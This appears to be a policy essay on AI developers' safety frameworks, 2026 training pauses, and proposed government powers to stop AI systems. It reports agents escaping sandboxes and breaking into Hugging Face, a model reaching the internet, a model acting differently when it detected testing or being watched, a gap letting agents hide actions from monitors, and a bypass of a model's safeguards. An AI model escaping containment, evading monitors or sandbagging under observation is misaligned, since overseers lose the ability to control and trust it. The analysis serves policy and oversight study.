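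Letting companies revise their own safety policies is a reasonable way to learn, but it also gives them a lot of room to escape their commitments. A company that rewrites its promise to stop may be correcting a mistake or avoiding the burden of stopping, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further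 safeguards. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The thresholds in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. The framework lists several other dangers separately for research, including models that undermine their safeguards, copy themselves, or deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI did not think it understood these dangers well enough to set thresholds. A model could therefore misbehave in one of these ways without reaching any threshold in the framework.

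Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted models into safety levels, inspired by those used in American biology laboratories. A model at the second level might give instructions for a biological weapon, but no more reliably than an internet search. A model at the third level could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge make one. If Anthropic couldn't introduce the third level's safeguards at once, it had to use a temporary measure, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

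The policy had an early trial in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, reports that safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei told them to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay of about a week painful because of the competition.

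### What the policies commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the policies of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Most developers could score much higher using existing practices, since a company that copied the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

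In their view, a policy should state how much risk the company will accept, how it will measure the risk, and how strong its safeguards must be at each level. It should also commit the company to pausing if the safeguards fall short. They treat this as part of risk analysis and evaluation, where even the best practices combined scored only 39% and the median was 17%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive with special responsibility for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

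These grades measure what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. The graders also used a template that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped develop. But their evidence on wording is hard to dismiss, because a reader can't check whether a company kept a promise to do whatever it thought appropriate.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, reads some of the same policies more generously and finds firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. His examples come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which may have written clearer commitments to stop than the other nine companies.

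Mengesha's main complaint is that each company plans alone and for one hazard at a time. The current policies have no trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but can't improve itself any further. Rival companies, cloud providers and governments would have to work out their responses during the crisis. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they all wanted to avoid the disaster. He expects developers to behave similarly if they can't see how the others would respond.

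Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their plans for hypothetical emergencies chosen by an independent panel. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. Participants might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met. Breaking a promise would then cost them money, as it would for Schelling's house buyer, who made a bet with a third person. But someone outside the company would have to establish that the trigger had been met, and would need access to the company's tests to do so.

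### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

Several policies let a developer relax its requirements in response to what other developers do. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided this doesn't raise the overall risk. OpenAI also promises to announce the change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause, so even its promise to pause wasn't quite unconditional. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

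The companies argue that strict safeguards achieve little once someone else has released an equally dangerous model without them. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Suppose a terrorist with access to an unprotected model has a 4% chance of carrying out an attack. If one such model is already available, a second adds almost nothing to that chance. But suppose instead that each poorly contained model has an independent 4% chance of escaping and causing a disaster. A second model then raises the total risk from 4% to 7.8%, adding almost as much as the first did. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better reason to relax controls on what users can ask than to relax the containment of the model itself.

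The clause can also lower standards across the industry, because one company releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is enough to let all the others relax theirs. If eleven rivals each have a 5% chance of doing this in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is 43%. OpenAI's condition that it keep stronger safeguards than the rival would limit the damage, but the rival's safeguards would still determine how far everyone else could lower theirs. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards.

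In trade agreements, an escape clause worked best when the penalty for using it was high enough to deter routine use and somebody could check that the government had paid it. The clauses in AI developers' safety policies do poorly on both counts. A developer that relaxes its safeguards saves money, and its only penalty is embarrassment. The trigger is also fully self-judging, because the developer itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are inadequate and whether the overall risk has risen, although it can see little of what the rival does internally.

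Legal penalties add little so far. Under a California law, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that used an escape clause in its framework could argue that it had complied.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives the commercial reason for such clauses. Each week a company holds back, it can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

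### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, published in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to report regularly on its models' risks.

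Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The company that stopped would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This argument is serious, and the cases in which nobody believed a strict promise support it. If Anthropic would have rewritten its promise as soon as a pause became expensive, the promise gave outsiders false comfort, and they are better off knowing what the company will do.

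The best argument against the change is that the old promise was meant to apply when rivals were racing ahead. A developer gives up little by promising to wait only when it has a comfortable lead. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so each can plausibly deny being far enough ahead to stop. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to prepare its safeguards early, just as a firm pollution cap gives an industry a reason to buy cleaner equipment.

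Anthropic can very easily avoid pausing under the new arrangement. Its leaders decide whether the company is ahead and whether the risk is significant, and if they answer no to either question, it carries on. The reports could help outsiders check the leaders' judgment of the risk. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds these reports valuable and often embarrassing for the companies, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. The old promise was only slightly better protected, since Anthropic could remove it by publishing a new version, but critics could at least see the removal and object to it. A decision that the company isn't far enough ahead to pause may never become public.

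### What stopped training in 2026

Three stops in 2026 show how much the written triggers mattered in practice:

| Stop | What produced it | What governed the restart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in August | A break-in by its agents, and early evidence that a model might reach a written threshold | Security standards for much of the work, judgement for the largest training run |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Judgement, after a model reached the internet | OpenAI's confidence in its new safeguards |
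| Anthropic, November to January | Judgement, with no incident | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the restrictions that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, on August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, on the latest models it intended to release.

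The written threshold therefore contributed to the stop, but OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), many projects had to wait until OpenAI moved them to computer systems that met its new security standards, which is a fairly clear rule for restarting them. The largest training run stayed on hold until OpenAI had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would act as intended, but the company did not say how much evidence would be enough. It was also rewriting the framework that contained the threshold.

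Unlike a hurricane's air pressure, a model's behaviour may change when it is being tested, so a trigger based on that behaviour may fail to fire when it should. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

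OpenAI also introduced a much faster trigger in August. Its monitoring system was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing used by the activity it covered.

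In September, a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

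OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and tightened its network restrictions. It reported no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, but routes that take more effort may still exist.

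OpenAI did not need outside approval to resume frontier AI training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed, they still had not verified the fixes.

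### A faster brake and a different default

In November, OpenAI announced a central halt system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job receives an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone cancels that permission, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. The system doesn't rely on the job to shut itself down. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request.

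This deals with the mechanical part of September's failure. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system decides to stop a job. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether the trigger is too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

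OpenAI's rules for continuing development may matter more than its means of pausing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes this standard as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training also had to run without live internet access.

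An if-then commitment lets work continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous, while a safety case requirement stops work until someone shows that the risk is acceptable. Ackerman's emergency powers resemble the safety case requirement, since they lapse unless the legislature votes to extend them. But his scheme increasingly requires votes from the government's opponents, whereas OpenAI reviews its own safety cases.

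OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The arrangement could make a dishonest safety case harder to sustain, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop or restart.

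### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it could then meet. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

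The delay is evidence for leaving such decisions to judgement, since Anthropic stopped nine months after withdrawing its unconditional promise. But outsiders can't check it, which makes the evidence weaker. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. But the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic delayed something, but objects that the company alone decides when the work is good enough to resume.

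Nor did the announcement obviously cost Anthropic anything with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, although index funds also had to buy them.

Six weeks may be long enough to improve Anthropic's security, but it gives society very little time to prepare. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require international coordination.

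Anthropic also adopted a suspension with a fixed length. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Each delay is still more than twice as long as the wait, presumably because the wait recurs with every new model.

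Work restarts automatically when the waiting period ends, so nobody has to decide that the danger has passed. But this means work can restart even if nobody has made the model safer. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which can continue during the wait, and what counts as capabilities research, which can't.

Amodei opposes a general halt but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out, or why he would then stop. The promise includes no test for whether Anthropic can build AI safely, and a company that has just raised $81 billion from new shareholders would be under great pressure not to conclude that it can't.

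### Asking for a way to slow down together

Employees of the leading developers had already called for more than separate company policies. In their July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let governments and companies slow down every leading developer on purpose. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports 1,224 signatures, and Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* gives a later total of more than 1,300. Both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support.

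The statement's signers wanted the option of a slowdown but weren't asking for one immediately, and the statement did not stop any training. thezvi thinks that asking only for the option helped attract signers who disagree about how great the danger is or how soon anyone should act. It also postponed the hardest questions: what should trigger a slowdown, who should declare it, and when development should speed up again.

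Lifland would act sooner. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. His plan, too, has an exception that depends on a rival's behavior, but governments would first have tried to make it unnecessary through an agreement.

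## Government powers to stop an AI system

The developers in the previous section chose to pause, but in June 2026 the US government forced a stop. It ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two models released three days earlier, and Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone.

### The order of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying system with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that caught requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defending computer systems.

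The order was an export control, a rule that normally keeps sensitive technology out of foreign hands. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, notes that the government has neither published the letter nor stated its legal basis.

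The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models kept running. Greenberg Traurig's legal guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to identify foreign users. With a way to do this, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But the government was worried about a kind of misuse that Americans could have carried out just as easily.

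Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, and that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

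The government never published a full case for the order. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying afterwards that officials had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. There is still a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and the safeguards kept the public from using that ability. When officials learned of one weakness in the safeguards, they couldn't know that evening whether there were more serious ones.

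That argument could justify a stop of a few days while experts checked, but it is harder to use it to justify the nineteen days that Fable 5 was unavailable. Anthropic had an interest in how its own tests turned out, but it also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The order therefore looks like a false alarm, at least about this bypass.

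On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to future models and their safeguards.

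Perez points out that this return followed a sensible sequence of repair, checking and gradual reopening, which AI laws almost entirely neglect. But nobody had written the sequence down beforehand, so on June 12 Anthropic couldn't tell its customers what it would have to fix or how long they would wait. The government was also in a strong position to ask for promises about future models.

OpenAI also delayed a model's release that month at the government's request, under voluntary agreements, though it protested. An executive order from earlier in June expressly did not authorise compulsory approval of new models. No law gave officials a general power to stop an AI system, but they obtained one stop through export controls and one delay through a request OpenAI did not feel free to ignore.

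### Why stopping takes more than a switch

Perez thinks the term "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem. He argues that anyone designing a power to stop something must settle four matters, which he calls the dimensions of stopping:

- technical affordances: what it is possible to interrupt, where, how quickly and with what side effects;
- interruption authority: who may stop what, and over whose objection;
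- epistemic triggers: what evidence justifies a stop;
- epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts in deciding on a stop or contesting one.

In June, only the first was reasonably clear, because Anthropic could cut off access to its own models. The company and the government disagreed about the other three.

Even a simple stop mechanism can fail. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. The escalator had a marked stop button that anyone was allowed to press, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

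Stopping a system can also be dangerous. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train. They followed railway instructions and shut down the engine, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

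AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to stop than either. Perez lists six places to interrupt one: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the model's developer cuts off its output, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the program's server is shut down, someone can restart the program on another server. None of these steps recalls messages the agent has sent or reverses payments it has made, and a capable agent may also work against attempts to stop it.

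### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out what happens in practice. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently of each other. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of those cases, which left 1,213.

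Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the system's use while the harm was continuing. For example, a Californian shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days after one ran into a child, but Perez did not count this because the harm was already over.

By this standard, nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Of the 241 stops, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. In 2021, for example, California's motor vehicle department suspended one company's permit to test driverless cars, and a Brazilian court later halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

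In 340 of the incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal power to require it or nobody had built the technical means:

| Type of harm | Legal power missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

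Among AI systems that acted with little supervision, such as driverless cars and robots, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases.

The database probably misses many successful stops, because a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. The two models agreed about what had stopped a system in 80% of incidents, but about whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed beforehand, most of which favoured the answer that weakened his own argument. He also rechecked 24 difficult or important cases on which the models agreed, and changed five of them, so the models sometimes agreed on an answer he judged wrong.

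The finding that legal powers are usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to count harms from AI-generated material on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing legal power. Counting those cases as technical gaps would also be reasonable, since nobody can reliably screen such material in advance, and would lower the legal share from 80% to 41%.

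The rule does not explain the opposite result for physical harm and autonomous systems, although those groups are small. That result matters more for emergency powers, because an official's order achieves nothing if nobody can carry it out. The data can't show how well existing powers would work against an AI system that resists, since only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that did.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

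Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies for governing AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Aviation regulators set much clearer rules for resuming operation. After two crashes, the US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The order set no date for the fleet's return, which depended on fixing the fault. The authority lifted the ban in November 2020 and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

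On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the federal government power to stop AI systems. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two days earlier. Lawmakers cite the incident as evidence against relying only on developers' voluntary promises, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

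The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. Each year, the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions of which companies and systems are covered.

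The department could order a company to act after any of four kinds of incident, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
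- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

The response must be proportionate to the incident. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures that companies could use when there is a credible risk of an incident. These range from slowing the system or disabling one of its abilities to shutting it down completely. Three of the four triggers can apply before anyone gets hurt, so Perez's criticism that the bill reacts to past incidents and not to imminent harm is only partly fair.

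A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check that it has. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

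Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, such as disobeying an order. The threat is weakest against the largest companies. A daily fine of $20 million would take about fifteen days' revenue from a company that earned $500 million a year from its system, but only about three and a half hours' revenue from one that earned $50 billion.

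The bill might not have applied to either episode that drew attention to the problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face began inside a structured test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face stopped the break-in with its own defences, without a government order. The bill probably would not have covered the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards either, since the bypass caused no known damage and a person was directing the model.

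On November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to a leadership post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) links to two other bills in Congress on the same subject.

### Stop powers elsewhere

Other governments already have some of the powers that the bill would create:

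| Law | Who can order a stop | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities and the European Commission, by taking a system or model off the market | Mainly when it presents a risk or breaks the rules | No authority can use the stop button that the law requires |
| South Korea's informatisation law | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | No single body is in charge, and the recipient can refuse for good cause |
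| Vietnam's AI law | The responsible state agencies | A serious incident, when necessary | No rule for restarting |
| China's rules for humanlike AI services | Internet and other regulators | The provider refuses to correct a problem | They apply to a service and not to the model beneath it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | One of the four kinds of incident | No time limit and no rule for restarting |

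The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". It doesn't define a safe state, which is the same problem the firefighters in Quebec ran into. The organisation using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The organisation largely decides for itself whether that is the case, and has to rely on instructions and information from the developer. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

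China's 2026 rules for humanlike AI services cover preparation more fully. Providers must have an emergency response plan and set security requirements in advance for closing a service down. If they discover a major security threat, they must limit or stop the service and keep the records. They must also notify users before a service ends. Perez thinks the rules mainly serve to control information, and they formally trigger a government order when a provider refuses to make corrections, which would be slow in an emergency.

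California has come close to creating a power to stop AI systems more than once. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The state later required developers to report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but it did not give the agency that receives the reports the power to stop the model. Feldgoise and colleagues note that Newsom issued an executive order in September 2026 to advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

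### Objections to a government off switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. For example, the bill's fourth trigger, pursuing an unintended goal, could arguably apply both to a shopping assistant that keeps recommending a product its operator wants to drop and to a system that is copying itself onto other computers.

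A narrower definition would be clearer but more likely to leave out a danger nobody had imagined. Graduated orders, like the graduated triggers discussed earlier, reduce the harm a vague definition can do. Governments can also settle many questions beforehand. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to know the source of an incident, the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Perez would require, before deployment, an interruption plan that binds every company whose help would be needed to stop the system. An official would still have to judge whether to order a stop, but wouldn't have to spend the first hours finding out whom to contact.

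A second objection is that officials could misuse the power, perhaps to punish a company that had annoyed them or to favour its rival. The bill requires a report to Congress after each order and allows court review, but orders don't expire and the court has no deadline, so a company could win its case after its customers had already left.

This has happened to another industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

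Perez proposes that every emergency order give reasons, state the conditions for resuming operation, and expire after a short time unless the agency justifies it again. Experience with American emergency declarations suggests that someone other than the agency should also have to approve the renewal.

Supporters of a stop power can reply that the government can already stop an AI system without a dedicated law, as it did with Fable 5, on a trigger it never published. A statute with stated triggers and court review would be better for developers. But the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't restrict the use of export controls, so an official who wanted to avoid its conditions could send another letter like the one in June.

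The third objection is that a kill switch could give people false confidence. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and the bill wouldn't cover smaller companies. Feldgoise and colleagues note that blocking an account might be enough to stop a malicious customer, but an agent that has escaped unnoticed could require broader measures and more coordination. If lawmakers thought a switch could handle both cases, they might neglect security and testing.

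A switch that works only on models running on their developers' own or rented servers would still cover many of the most powerful ones. Anthropic's withdrawal in June showed that a company can cut off a very widely used model quickly, though that model wasn't trying to stay on. The bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and regular drills would better show what the switch can do. Each extra switch also gives attackers a target. Perez warns that an attacker could impersonate an official and order a shutdown, so the system has to verify each command without involving the agent it is meant to stop.

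### Keeping services running

A regulator will hesitate to shut down a system that hospitals and banks depend on. Suppose a stop would prevent 100 units of harm in a crisis, but an unnecessary stop would cause 20. By the earlier formula, she should wait until the probability of a crisis is about 17%. If good backups reduce the harm from an unnecessary stop to 5 units, she can act at about 5%. Backups therefore let her stop a dangerous system earlier, besides protecting the people who use it.

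The simplest backup is an older model. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, and one of them now answers the requests that Fable 5's new classifier blocks. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the department consider requiring companies to move operations that depend on an AI system to a backup system or an earlier version. But an older model doesn't help if it has the same fault, or if the problem is in the servers that run both models.

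Switching to another company's model avoids this difficulty, but the other companies may not have enough capacity for everyone. Suppose one provider handles 40% of all AI work, and its rivals could each take on 10% more than they do now. Together they could absorb 6% of all AI work, or 15% of the displaced work. Somebody would have to decide, preferably before an outage, which users to serve first, such as whether hospitals come before online shops.

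Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service when AI is interrupted, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or keeping the water running. Existing American rules for these industries cover emergencies and recovery but don't require organisations to be able to deliver their services without AI. Such a duty would be expensive, because staff gradually lose the ability to do tasks they never do by hand. Perez also wants the regulator to prepare to work without the AI systems it might order stopped.

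Other precautions limit how much an agent can do before anyone stops it. A bank could hold large transfers before making them final, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable and store copies of essential records where its agents can't reach them. Perez would impose delays only where the possible harm justifies them and waiting isn't itself dangerous. For physical machines, he wants a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use, like the stop button on an escalator.

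### Stopping AI across borders

In June, one government's order to one company ended access to a model everywhere. Other governments can keep a foreign model off their own markets, but they can't shut it down at its source. Several international proposals would make the power to stop AI systems depend less on where a developer is located.

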